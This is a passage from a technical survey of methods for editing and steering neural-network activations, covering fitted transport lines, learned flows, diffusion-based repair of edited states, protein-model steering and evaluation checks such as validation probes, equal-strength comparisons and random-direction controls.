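The table compares the fitted lines with a version that only shifts each neuron's average, both at full strength. The first two rows give the share of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic, and the remaining rows give accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

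| Test | Model | No edit | Average shift | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic text | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from moving the average, and matching the spread adds little. Spread mattered more when Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about subjects such as football. With fitted lines, the subject appeared most reliably at a strength of about 1, where the median probability that a text was about it was 0.87. The average shift worked best at a strength of about 2.5. Fitted lines therefore have the practical advantage of working without tuning the strength, even where the best results are similar.

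The method matches neurons individually, so it can miss how they vary together. Because it pairs sorted values, the slope ω is never negative, and applying an increasing straight line to each neuron leaves the correlation between any two unchanged. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 without the concept and −0.9 with it, their edited activations will still have a correlation of 0.9. If their averages and spreads are also the same in both groups, the fitted lines leave the activations unchanged. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they treat neurons as independent to save memory and computation. They also fit the lines to averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so the match may not hold at a single token.

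### Following a learned velocity

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single step with a path that can bend. Their method, FLAS, moves the activation according to a differential equation,

dh/dt = v(h, t, c),

where c is a written description of the concept and v is a small network that computes a direction and speed. In practice, FLAS takes N steps over a total time s:

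hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (s/N) · v(hₖ, ks/N, c).

A longer time gives a stronger edit. If v always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with strength s.

To train v in FLAS, Jin and colleagues ran the frozen language model on the edited activations and rewarded v when the model predicted a text that displays the concept. They used about 16,000 concepts and added a penalty that kept the directions for different concepts apart. Despite its name, FLAS does not learn a density. Its training never compares the edited activations with natural ones, so it favours natural states only as far as they help produce the right text.

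The evaluation used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. The table gives average scores on the concepts used in training and on 100 new ones. HyperSteer is a network that generates a steering vector from a description, and LoReFT learns a separate low-dimensional edit for each concept.

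| Method | Gemma-2-2B, trained | Gemma-2-2B, new | Gemma-2-9B, trained | Gemma-2-9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Activation Transport, one layer | 0.144 | – | 0.270 | – |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

The lead over prompting is large on the smaller model but only 0.022 on new concepts with the larger one. Jin and colleagues estimate that choosing a different 100 concepts could raise or lower the smaller model's score by about 0.038. The comparison with Activation Transport is also weak, because Jin and colleagues fitted that method to 72 pairs of examples per concept, while Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences on each side to add a subject.

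Taking several steps helps. On new concepts, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. It also slows generation, by 52% on the smaller model and 39% on the larger one. The paths bend sharply, with early steps pointing in different directions from later ones. Jin and colleagues interpret this as movement along the activation manifold, but they did not measure how far the edited states were from natural ones, and a path can bend without staying on the manifold.

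A good score doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. For the concept "numerical references", the model explained why city lights hide the stars by citing 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in environmental damage. This answer scored 1.20, while the prompted model's ordinary explanation scored 0.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to producing edits that end on natural states. It trains a flow to turn random noise into natural activations that fit a written description. The training objective, flow matching, is related to the diffusion models in the next section. To edit an activation, the method runs the flow part of the way backward under a description of the current behaviour, then forward under a description of the wanted one. If the two descriptions are the same, the activation returns to where it started, apart from numerical error.

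For a single neuron, a perfect flow run all the way back and forward would preserve the order of the values. It would therefore pair values the same way Activation Transport does, without being limited to a straight line. With many neurons, it could also change how they vary together.

On ten AxBench concepts, UniSteer outscored the best of four other editing methods on two Qwen models (0.74 to 0.56 and 0.68 to 0.60) but lost to LoReFT on a small Llama model (0.36 to 0.42). Shi and colleagues evaluated the resulting text but did not measure how natural the edited activations were. They also did not test long texts, extended conversations or complex reasoning, where a slightly unnatural state would have the most time to degrade the output.

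### Training an intervention to land near natural states

Grant and colleagues measure naturalness directly and train for it. Their method applies to DAS, which learns coordinates for a concept and copies them from one activation into another. Suppose an edit should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. They collect natural activations from inputs that already have both values and average them to get a target, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss is then

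½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where ĥ is the edited activation. It is smallest when ĥ equals the target. Training only changes the coordinates that DAS copies.

Grant and colleagues tested a modified version of the loss, applied only to the coordinates that carry the features, on a small network that sorts points into ten classes using two features, with 16 further coordinates of pure noise. With ordinary DAS training, which rewards the right answer, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations along these features was 0.032, and the edits produced the intended answer 99.7% of the time. With the new loss alone, the distance fell to 0.007, and the edits produced the intended answer 99.9% of the time.

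The second version matched the first's accuracy even though its training never used the network's answers. Ordinary DAS can reach the right answer through any pathway that works, including one that natural inputs leave inactive. Training only on natural targets removes the incentive to use such pathways. The learned coordinates also transferred better to classes absent from training.

Grant and colleagues added the loss to ordinary DAS training on a seven-billion-parameter language model. When they gave the loss a small weight, the distance fell while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The task used continuous values, so few existing examples matched the combination they wanted, and they had to generate a matching input for every edit. Someone correcting several of 112 bird concepts would face the same difficulty, since many combinations may never occur in the data.

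The average of natural activations can also be a poor target. The circuit from the second section assigns the average of its two class A examples to class B, so an edit that hit this target exactly would not change the answer. Averages are safer when the activations for each combination of values form a single compact cluster, as in the synthetic task.

Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance between edited and natural states does not rule out hidden pathways and "only reduces the risk surface". In Liu and Chen's experiments, edits that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than genuine edits were. Even a well-trained edit therefore needs a separate check that later neurons stay within their natural ranges.

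## Denoising an edited activation with a diffusion prior

The Generative Latent Prior (GLP), which Luo and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, learns what a language model's activations normally look like and, after an edit, moves the edited activation toward them. It needs no concept labels and works on edits from any source, such as steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. But it has no information about which concept the user changed, so it can undo part of the change.

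### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by practising on data with noise mixed in. Many image generators work this way. Luo and colleagues applied the method to activations. They recorded one billion of them from a middle layer of Llama 1B or 8B as the model read web text, and trained a separate network, the denoiser, on them. They first standardised the activations, so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1. Each training step works as follows:

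1. Take a standardised natural activation z₀ and draw a noise vector ε of the same length from a standard normal distribution.
2. Draw a noise level t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε.
3. Give the denoiser z_t and t, and train its output u(z_t, t) to match the velocity ε − z₀, using the squared error.

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, and the velocity is the direction and speed of that movement. Moving backward along the velocity removes the noise. For example, if one coordinate of z₀ is 2 and its noise is −1, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 1.25 and the velocity is −3. Subtracting 0.25 · (−3) from 1.25 recovers the original value, 2.

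Many pairs of activation and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the denoiser learns their average velocity. That average depends on which activations are common, so by learning it, the denoiser also learns what natural activations look like. The denoiser is a deep stack of blocks like those that process each token separately in Llama. This structure doesn't require activations to be built from straight directions or from a small number of active features. The priors for Llama 1B had between 0.5 and 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest was more than twice the size of the language model.

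### The repair step by step

Once the prior is trained, repairing an activation h takes five steps:

1. **Edit.** Change h in any way, for example to h′ = h + αv.
2. **Standardise.** Compute z = (h′ − μ) / σ for each coordinate, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training.
3. **Add noise.** Draw a new ε and replace z with (1 − t_start) z + t_start ε. Luo and colleagues set t_start to 0.5.
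4. **Denoise.** Start at t = t_start and repeat 20 times: replace z with z − (t_start / 20) · u(z, t), then lower t by t_start / 20.
5. **Restore the scale.** Compute μ + σz and run the rest of the language model on the result.

The method adds noise to the steered activation before denoising it because the denoiser was trained on mixtures of natural activations and noise, and a steered activation without noise would be unlike its training data. The noise hides small differences between edited and natural activations, and the denoiser then fills in natural values.

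Large differences between edited and natural activations remain detectable after noise is added. Suppose natural values of a coordinate follow a standard normal distribution and an edit sets it to 6. At t_start = 0.5, the mixture of the edited value and noise averages 3, while mixtures made from natural values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The edited mixture is therefore still 4.2 standard deviations from the natural mean, in a region where the denoiser had almost no training.

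Taking 20 small steps also matters because a single large step would output the average of all the natural activations that could have produced the mixture. That average can be unnatural, for instance when it falls between two clusters. Small steps let the denoiser converge on one of these activations as the noise disappears.

### How the noise level changes the edit

For normally distributed activations and a perfect denoiser, one can calculate the result exactly. A coordinate with variance 1 and edited value x ends up, on average, at

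(1 − t) x / √((1 − t)² + t²),

where t is t_start. The numerator is what remains of x after mixing. The denominator is the standard deviation of natural values after mixing, which the denoiser stretches back to 1. At t = 0.5, an edited value of 6 first shrinks to 3 and then grows to 4.2. The new noise adds a random part with a standard deviation of t / √((1 − t)² + t²), or 0.71.

The table also includes the earlier two-coordinate layer, where the closest edit, (2, 0), was unnatural because the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9. The table's last column gives the average squared Mahalanobis distance, D², including the effect of the noise. Natural states in this layer have an average D² of 2.

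| t_start | Average result for a coordinate set to 6 | Random spread | Average result for (2, 0) | Average D² for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 21.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.24 | (1.77, 0.20) | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.71 | (1.11, 0.51) | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.97 | (0.40, 0.25) | 2.1 |

At t_start = 0.5, the state becomes much more natural, but 44% of the requested change in the first coordinate is lost. At 0.8, the state is almost as typical as a natural one, mostly because so little of the edit is left. Noise removes differences fastest in directions where natural states hardly vary. At t_start = 0.5, only 30% of the edit remains along (1, −1), compared with 81% along (1, 1), so the second coordinate rises even though it wasn't edited.

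A user can compensate for the repair weakening the edit by asking for a larger change. If the first coordinate is set to 3.6 before the repair, it averages 2 afterward, and the second averages 0.91. The average D² is then 9.4, which is less than half that of the unrepaired (2, 0) but still well above 4, the value for the most probable state with the wanted first coordinate. Methods should be compared at equal concept strength, because at equal edit size a repaired activation can look more natural simply because the repair weakened the edit.

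Noise also replaces information that the edit was not meant to change. If a coordinate has variance 1 and is independent of the others, half the variance of its repaired value comes from the new noise when t_start = 0.5. If that coordinate helped separate two similar bird species, repairing a wing-colour edit could change the model's answer because of the noise rather than the wing colour. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest also giving the denoiser the clean original activation.

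### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

The usual alternative for describing a language model's activations is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each one as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature and most of the strengths f are zero. The part of h that this sum misses is the reconstruction error. Running the language model on the sum alone therefore changes its behaviour even when nobody has edited a feature.

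Many researchers add the reconstruction error back after an edit. If they set feature k to a new value c, the edited activation is dec(f′) + [h − dec(f)], where dec is the decoder, f holds the original strengths and f′ the new ones. Since the decoder is linear, the other features cancel, leaving h + (c − f_k) d_k. This is ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the input. It preserves all the details of h but doesn't ensure that the result stays among natural activations.

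Luo and colleagues compared the GLP with sparse autoencoders in two ways. The first used the Fréchet distance, which measures how different two clouds of activations are from their means m and covariances Σ:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Activations that the GLP generated from pure noise were at a distance of 0.53 from real ones. The autoencoder's reconstructions were at 1.99, even though its inputs were real activations. Two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart, which serves as the floor.

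The distance used here compares only means and covariances. A single normal distribution fitted to the activations would also score close to the floor, even if it often produced states in the empty space between two clusters. The comparison therefore shows that the autoencoder's reconstructions are measurably distorted, but not that the GLP has learned the curved shape of the natural region.

The second comparison measured how much worse the language model predicted text when its activations were replaced with rebuilt ones. The loss rose by 0.051 with the GLP and by 0.198 with the autoencoder, so perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by about 5% and 22%. This is stronger evidence because the result depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

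### Steering with and without the repair

Because stronger steering degrades the text, Luo and colleagues looked at the best fluency achieved at each level of the concept, called the concept–fluency frontier. They varied the steering strength and compared the frontiers with and without the GLP in three settings:

- **Sparse-autoencoder features.** They steered Llama 8B along 500 feature directions, with five instructions for each. The added vector was between 0.2 and 2 times as long as an average activation.
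- **Persona vectors.** They made the chat version of Llama 8B more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination and collected 200 answers for each trait. The GLP had trained only on activations from the base model, so it also had to transfer to the chat version.
- **Positive sentiment.** They steered completions of 100 neutral sentence openings along a difference of means.

The repair improved the frontier in all three settings. Luo and colleagues also publish pairs of outputs with matched fluency. After the opening "as a young child,", plain steering toward positive sentiment repeated "I was a very good student" until the text ended, while the repaired version continued with a sentence about being fascinated by a story. In another example, the plain completion mentioned plans to build something with a long string of zeros, where the repaired version had a 1,000-kilometre railway line.

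Fluent text can still fail to follow the instruction, though. In one example, the feature stood for proper nouns and significant dates, and the instruction was to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. Plain steering produced a long list of multiple-choice options. The repaired model expressed the concept better, inventing a history of the equation with years and a stay in China, but it never gave the real solution, x = 4.

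A language model scored both concept and fluency in the main comparisons, so its biases could affect the results. For sentiment, Luo and colleagues also ran a test on 1,000 openings, scoring the concept with a sentiment classifier and fluency with Llama's average log-probability for the text. The GLP again improved the frontier for both positive and negative sentiment. Repeated phrases are easy to predict and can raise log-probability, so this measure probably didn't favour the repaired text.

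The repair helped most when the added vector was longer than the average activation. This fits the calculation above, because the noise removes about the same amount of information whatever the size of the edit, but a small edit leaves less to repair. The evidence is therefore strongest for steering that would otherwise produce broken text. Correcting one mistaken concept in a classifier may need a much smaller edit, and the experiments don't show whether the repair would make the classifier's answer more accurate.

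### Scaling the prior

Larger priors with more training data predicted the velocity better. If C is the computation used for training, the denoiser's loss followed

L(C) = E + A · C^(−0.169),

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation and A is a constant. At this rate, halving the gap to E takes about 60 times as much computation. Steering scores improved roughly in a straight line as the loss fell, so the loss can help in choosing between priors without generating text from each one. Luo and colleagues measured this relationship only for sentiment steering with vectors at least as long as the average activation.

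Using a large prior also takes a lot of compute. Each repair runs the denoiser 20 times per edited token. With the 3.3-billion-parameter prior, this takes roughly 50 times as much arithmetic as running Llama 1B once.

Each GLP normally covers one layer, but Luo and colleagues also trained a single GLP for all 16 layers of Llama 1B by giving the denoiser each activation's layer as an input. Its samples for the middle layer were somewhat less accurate, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 compared with 0.55 for a prior trained on that layer alone.

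Both versions process each token separately, so the activations in a sentence can each look natural but not fit together, just as familiar concept vectors formed unfamiliar combinations in a bottleneck. Drawing the noise independently for each token makes this more likely.

### A test on protein models

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) applies the method to ESM-2, a network that predicts missing amino acids in a protein. Hinjos and Urcelay trained a prior with 80 million parameters on 500 million activations from the smallest version of ESM-2, which has only 8 million parameters. The Fréchet distance between the prior's samples and real activations was 2.4 times the distance between two samples of real activations, about the same ratio as for the original GLP.

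They then steered three properties: how strongly a protein repels water (hydrophobicity), its electric charge and its predicted instability. In each of 30 rounds, they masked a random 10% of the amino acids, steered the activations at those positions, repaired them with t_start = 0.7 and used ESM-2 to select new amino acids. After adding the steering vector, they rescaled each activation to its original length, so the edit changed only its direction.

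The table shows the effect of steering a property up minus the effect of steering it down, in standard deviations of the property among natural proteins. The percentages give the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation.

| Property | 13%, no repair | 13%, repaired | 64%, no repair | 64%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
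| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The repair strengthened the effect, even though it should shrink the edit according to the calculation for normal distributions. The size of an edit after repair therefore doesn't by itself predict its effect on the output. The effect may have grown because so much noise also erases details about which amino acid fits a particular place, giving the general push toward hydrophobic or charged amino acids more influence on the choice.

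The repair also changed unsteered proteins. At zero steering strength, repeated masking and resampling without the GLP moved very high and very low hydrophobicity toward the middle, whereas with the GLP, hydrophobicity rose from both starting points. The repair alone added about 1.8 standard deviations, mainly through more leucine and valine. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that moving activations toward high density also moves them toward the composition typical under the prior. They cancelled this bias by subtracting the effect of steering down from the effect of steering up, but someone who steers in only one direction could easily mistake the bias for successful steering.

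The denoiser's loss served as a measure of how natural the activations were. Strong steering for hydrophobicity raised the loss from 0.869 to 1.743, and a single repair lowered it to 0.944, removing over 90% of the increase. However, the same network repaired and scored the activations, so both steps would miss any natural states it had failed to learn.

The improvement in the middle of the network also disappeared once ESM-2 had chosen the amino acids over 30 rounds of sampling. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through the network again, the repaired group's activations were no more natural than the unrepaired group's.

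The finished proteins also looked less likely to fold. Before any changes, a structure predictor's average confidence ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 across the six starting groups. After 30 rounds without steering or repair, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.32. Confidence stayed close to its starting level only while the method had rewritten at most about 15% of a protein. Neither steering nor repair made much difference, so a better prior would not have solved this problem.

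Results with sparse autoencoders were weaker. Hinjos and Urcelay raised the feature that best detected each of four structural patterns, and the repair consistently improved results only for helices. Beta strands became less common. The zinc finger feature was the best detector of the four, but raising it never produced a zinc finger, and repairing an edit can't help if the chosen feature detects a concept but doesn't control it.

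### Smaller denoisers with mixed results

Several small projects have tried versions that need less compute, on older or smaller language models. *Steering Denoiser*, a student project on GPT-2 small, trained a network with 11.7 million parameters to clean up a steered activation in one step. The training examples were natural activations with one of 256 feature directions added to imitate steering. On six unseen features, the target feature was active 17.6% of the time at a perplexity of 151, compared with 16.1% at a perplexity of 193 for plain steering. The same network gave no improvement when it was trained on ordinary random noise, as the GLP is. Unlike the GLP, this version added no noise before cleaning up an edit, so steered activations didn't resemble its training examples.

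In *Steering Denoiser*, the version for Gemma-2-2B made things worse. At a steering strength of 1, denoising lowered the score for the "evil" trait from 13.0 to 1.5 and the score for coherence from 21.8 to 12.3, both out of 100. At a strength of 3, the denoiser removed about 75% of the activation's length. A one-step denoiser tends to output the average of all the activations that could have produced its input. When the input is very unusual, that average approaches the mean of all activations, so the network erases the activation instead of repairing it. A second Gemma denoiser, trained like the successful one for GPT-2, had a far lower training error but left unfamiliar directions almost unchanged. So the GLP's link between loss and usefulness doesn't hold for every denoiser.

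*Learned activation priors for steering GPT-2 small* addresses the loss of the concept more directly. It sets the activation's coordinate along the concept's direction to the desired value, then lets a denoiser change only the remaining directions. In the two-coordinate example, this method would ideally keep the first coordinate at 2 and raise the second toward 1.8.

The denoiser passed a test of recovering deliberately damaged activations, undoing 77% of the damage. But denoising after setting the coordinate made the language model's predictions slightly worse than setting the coordinate alone, raising the loss by 0.006. Setting the coordinate had raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.054, so there was little damage to repair. This result is compatible with the GLP's gains at much greater strengths. The project covers one layer of one small model, and *Constraint-Preserving Tangent Flow (16.5M)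 for GPT-2 small activations* notes that a larger control model was never finished.

### Keeping more of the original activation

UniSteer, the text-guided flow of Shi and colleagues, runs backward deterministically from the original activation. It can therefore preserve details that the GLP would replace with random noise.

Suppose a coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is 0 under the current description and 6 under the wanted one. Going back to a noise level of 0.5 and forward again moves a value of 0 to 1.8. Going back to 0.8 moves it to 4.5, and going all the way back moves it to 6. Two values that start 1 apart end 1 apart in every case. More noise therefore strengthens an edit in UniSteer, while in the GLP it weakens an edit the user has already made.

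The GLP needs only ordinary text, but UniSteer needs activations paired with descriptions, which Shi and colleagues took from about 270,000 labelled texts. UniSteer also takes the layer and the token's position as input, so it can change different parts of a reply differently. When the instruction was to start the reply with a certain phrase, its edits pointed most strongly in the matching direction at the beginning.

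UniSteer scored higher on persona traits than every other editing method that Shi and colleagues tested, though on the largest model it only narrowly beat ordinary steering, 81.8 to 80.7. These averages include only answers with coherence scores above 40, so they don't measure how often a method produced broken text. Shi and colleagues cite the GLP but didn't compare UniSteer with it.

FLAS, the learned path of Jin and colleagues, also starts from the original activation, and it can use information from earlier tokens. Without that information, its AxBench score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.969. This suggests that a prior over whole sequences could improve on one that treats each token alone, though the drop is modest and FLAS is not itself a prior.

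Another option is to guide the GLP's own denoising. Luo and colleagues found that single units inside the denoiser detect concepts well. On 113 yes-or-no tasks with Llama 8B, the best unit for each task averaged an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own neurons and 0.76 for sparse-autoencoder features. With all units available, both models reached 0.94, so the denoiser concentrates in single units information that the activations already contain. Hinjos and Urcelay propose holding such a unit at a chosen value while the denoiser runs, or using its gradient to guide each step. The concept would then shape the repaired activation from the start, but they leave the experiment to future work.

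## Choosing a method and checking that the edit survived

The right method depends mainly on whether anyone can still train the model, which concept labels exist and how much delay is acceptable. The plain edit is always worth trying first, because an unusual state may do no harm. If a repair seems necessary, it also needs to be tested, because it can make the state look natural by undoing the correction.

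### Choosing a method

1. **Can anyone retrain the model?** If not, go to question 5. Retraining suits people who want better answers, because the later layers can then learn from edited states. A researcher who wants to know how the existing network works has to leave it as it is.
2. **Do concept labels cover the training data?** If they cover only a small validation set, fine-tuning for intervenability is the natural choice. It took Laguna and colleagues between ten minutes and an hour, while training an image network from scratch took up to ten hours. On the bird photographs, however, the fine-tuned network was visibly less accurate than the original before any corrections.
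3. **Do the labelled concepts determine the answer?** If they do, a bottleneck with one number per concept and a label predictor trained on true values is the simplest option and responds well to corrections. If they don't, a CEM trained with RandInt can keep information that the labels leave out. IntCEM gains more from correct values but loses more from wrong ones, so it suits careful users.
4. **Will some inputs be noisy or otherwise unusual?** With a complete concept set, the one-number model recovers once users have corrected enough concepts. With an incomplete set, MixCEM is the better choice.
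5. **If the model is frozen, how long can a prediction take?** A small labelled set is enough to train a probe for the edit, and pairs of contrasting examples are enough for a steering vector. Measuring the edit with the Mahalanobis distance adds almost no delay, and an autoencoder adds one pass through a small network. A diffusion prior runs its denoiser about 20 times per token, so it makes most sense for strong steering that would otherwise break the text. Saving time with fewer steps is risky, because the samples of Luo and colleagues then covered less of the natural range.

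No repair will help if the frozen network doesn't use the concept or the probe can't detect it. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits based on an inaccurate probe are likely to be spurious. On chest X-rays, their probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.743. Nonlinear probes made corrections more effective on their synthetic data and animal photographs, so they are worth trying before a more elaborate repair.

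### Fixing the settings before the test

A repair adds its own settings, and anyone who tunes them on the test data will overestimate the benefit. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a study of ordinary steering, Raj (2026) selected the layer and strength on one set of data, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. Raj then tested the frozen settings on new data to measure how well they still worked.

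On the new data, only 37.5% of the selected edits kept their effect and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, while 72.7% did so with a limit of three points. Some edits that stayed within the limit still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure. Once a repair's settings are chosen, it should likewise be tested with the following four checks, on examples that played no part in that choice.

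### Repairing states that nobody has edited

The first check is to run the repair on unedited activations and measure how much worse the model gets. This degradation needs measuring again for each version of a model. The diffusion prior of Luo and colleagues, trained on the Llama 8B base model, raised perplexity by about 9% on the chat version, compared with 5% on the base model.

Plotting the activations can't replace measuring how an edit affects the model's predictions. The sparse autoencoder's reconstructions looked much like real activations along the two main axes of variation, but they harmed the predictions far more than the diffusion prior did.

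For a classifier, the useful figures are the change in accuracy and the number of answers that change. If the repair adds random noise, the check should cover several noise draws. It should also include any concept shift that the repair causes by itself. For example, repairing unsteered proteins made them more hydrophobic.

### Reading the concept with a second probe

The probe that guided an edit is unreliable for evaluating it, because the edit may have exploited that probe's mistakes. Canby, Davies and colleagues therefore used separate validation probes in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They trained the editing probes on 40% of their sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and used the rest for testing.

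They calculate two scores. Completeness measures whether the edit set the intended concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it is simply the second probe's probability for the wanted value. Selectivity measures whether another concept stayed the same:

1 − |p_after − p_before| / m,

where p is the second probe's probability for that other concept and m is the larger of p_before and 1 − p_before. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity gives an overall reliability score. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps the overall score low.

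Correlated concepts can also mislead the second probe. Canby and colleagues edited whether the language model BERT represented a sentence's subject as singular or plural, and checked that the edit left its representation of another noun's grammatical number unchanged. They dropped sentences from the validation probes' training data until the two nouns' numbers were independent. Otherwise, a probe for the subject might have partly relied on the other noun.

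None of the tested editing methods was reliable at every layer, but the more reliable ones had larger effects on BERT's answers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) still uses these scores, applying them to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A good score shows that the concept is readable after the edit, but it doesn't show that later layers use it, so the model's answer needs checking too.

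### Comparing edits at equal strength

A repair that halves an edit's strength will usually make the text more fluent, but so would a smaller edit with no repair. The third check is therefore to compare the repaired and plain edits after adjusting them so that the concept is equally strong in both, as measured by the second probe.

A repair that runs after the edit can remove part of what the steering added, so using the same steering strength with and without the repair is not enough to show that the edit survived. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) argues that its fluency safeguards don't weaken the intervention because the steering is identical with and without them, but that argument fails for a repair that runs after the edit. In one comparison by Luo and colleagues, the repaired model needed a strength of 3.0 to reach the fluency score that plain steering had at 2.0.

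Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, show how much strength and length can distort such comparisons. They describe an activation by its length and by its concept score, which is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept's direction. Adding a steering vector usually changes both. If the activation starts perpendicular to the concept's direction, adding enough of the vector to reach a score of γ multiplies its length by

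1 / √(1 − γ²).

That is 1.05 for a score of 0.3 and 1.40 for a score of 0.7.

The study covered seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. It compared six steering rules, including plain addition, addition followed by a return to the original length, and rotation toward the concept. To compare the rules at matched strength, Aparin and Gaintseva either set the same concept score for every token or searched for the steering strength that gave the same average score. They then kept the score fixed and changed only the length.

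The table shows perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the gain on the steering task in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 × length | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 1.2 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

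Lowering the concept score from 0.5 to 0.3 at the original length cuts perplexity from 7.98 to 1.71 and reduces the task gain by less than one point. A repair that only weakened the edit could therefore look very successful.

The activation's length also matters, but mainly for extreme edits. At a score of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduces perplexity by a factor of 1.8 without any learned prior, though the text is ruined at either length. At 0.3, the change in length makes almost no difference.

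The effect of length also depends on the steering rule. When every token received the same steering vector, restoring the original length barely changed the results. Two rules that preserved length and had the same average score could still differ greatly in perplexity, because they spread the edit differently across tokens. A fair comparison should therefore match the spread of concept strength as well as its average.

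An edit can still do harm when both strength and length are matched. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the two fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by about 22%, and by more when they turned it toward directions in which activations naturally vary a lot. A generative prior tends to change states along such directions, so its changes to the rest of the state may do harm even if they look natural. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test generative priors, and they edited only one layer per model.

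### Random directions and rescaled lengths

The fourth check uses two controls. The first replaces the concept's direction with a random one, keeping the edit's length and the repair the same. If the concept still appears, the repair or the disturbance is producing it.

One random direction isn't enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a single random direction lowered a measure of social events in generated stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction still had a much larger effect, shifting the measure 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

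*SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds of control direction. The first is completely random, and the second is random within the eight main directions of natural variation. The third averages the differences within the concept's own example pairs after flipping the sign of each difference at random. This is meant to keep the structure of the examples but remove their meaning, though the result can still point partly toward the concept.

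Raj instead matched controls by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated text. The real directions clearly outperformed these controls, random directions of equal length, and directions made from shuffled labels.

The second control rescales the plain edit to the length of the repaired activation. If this works as well as the repair, the learned prior is unnecessary.

### Correct edits that describe rare cases

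All of these checks can give good average results even when the repair fails for the patients who most need the correction. A generative prior moves a state toward common combinations of concepts, so it can move the state away from a correct edit that describes an uncommon one.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 chest X-rays show neither a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) nor a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain that air. Another 14 show only a tube, 5 show both, and 1 shows only a pneumothorax. A model has missed a pneumothorax, and a doctor corrects the error.

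In a simplified layer, one coordinate is 2 when a pneumothorax is present and 0 when it is absent. The layer represents the tube so clearly that it remains detectable after noise is added. At a noise level of 0.5, the diffusion repair first turns the corrected value of 2 into 1 + 0.5ε, where ε is the added noise.

With a single coordinate, a perfect denoiser preserves the order of noisy values. Among patients without a tube, only 1 in 81 natural states has a pneumothorax, so only the top 1 in 81 natural noisy values return to 2. The cut-off is about 1.20, and the doctor's correction survives in the 34% of noise draws that put it above that value. Among patients with a tube, 5 in 19 have a pneumothorax, so the cut-off falls to about 0.67 and the same correction survives in 75% of draws.

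The repair therefore erases most corrections for patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Since five in six pneumothorax patients in this example have a tube, 68% of corrections would survive overall, which hides the problem.

Better training of the prior wouldn't fix this, because the prior is already perfect here. Adding less noise would preserve more corrections but repair less. In a real layer, many coordinates may distinguish the two states, which would make the correction easier to preserve. Luo and colleagues did not test rare combinations of concepts separately, so we don't know how often corrections are lost in practice. Anyone testing a repair should collect enough rare cases to report them separately.

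### An invented example: the overlooked pneumothorax

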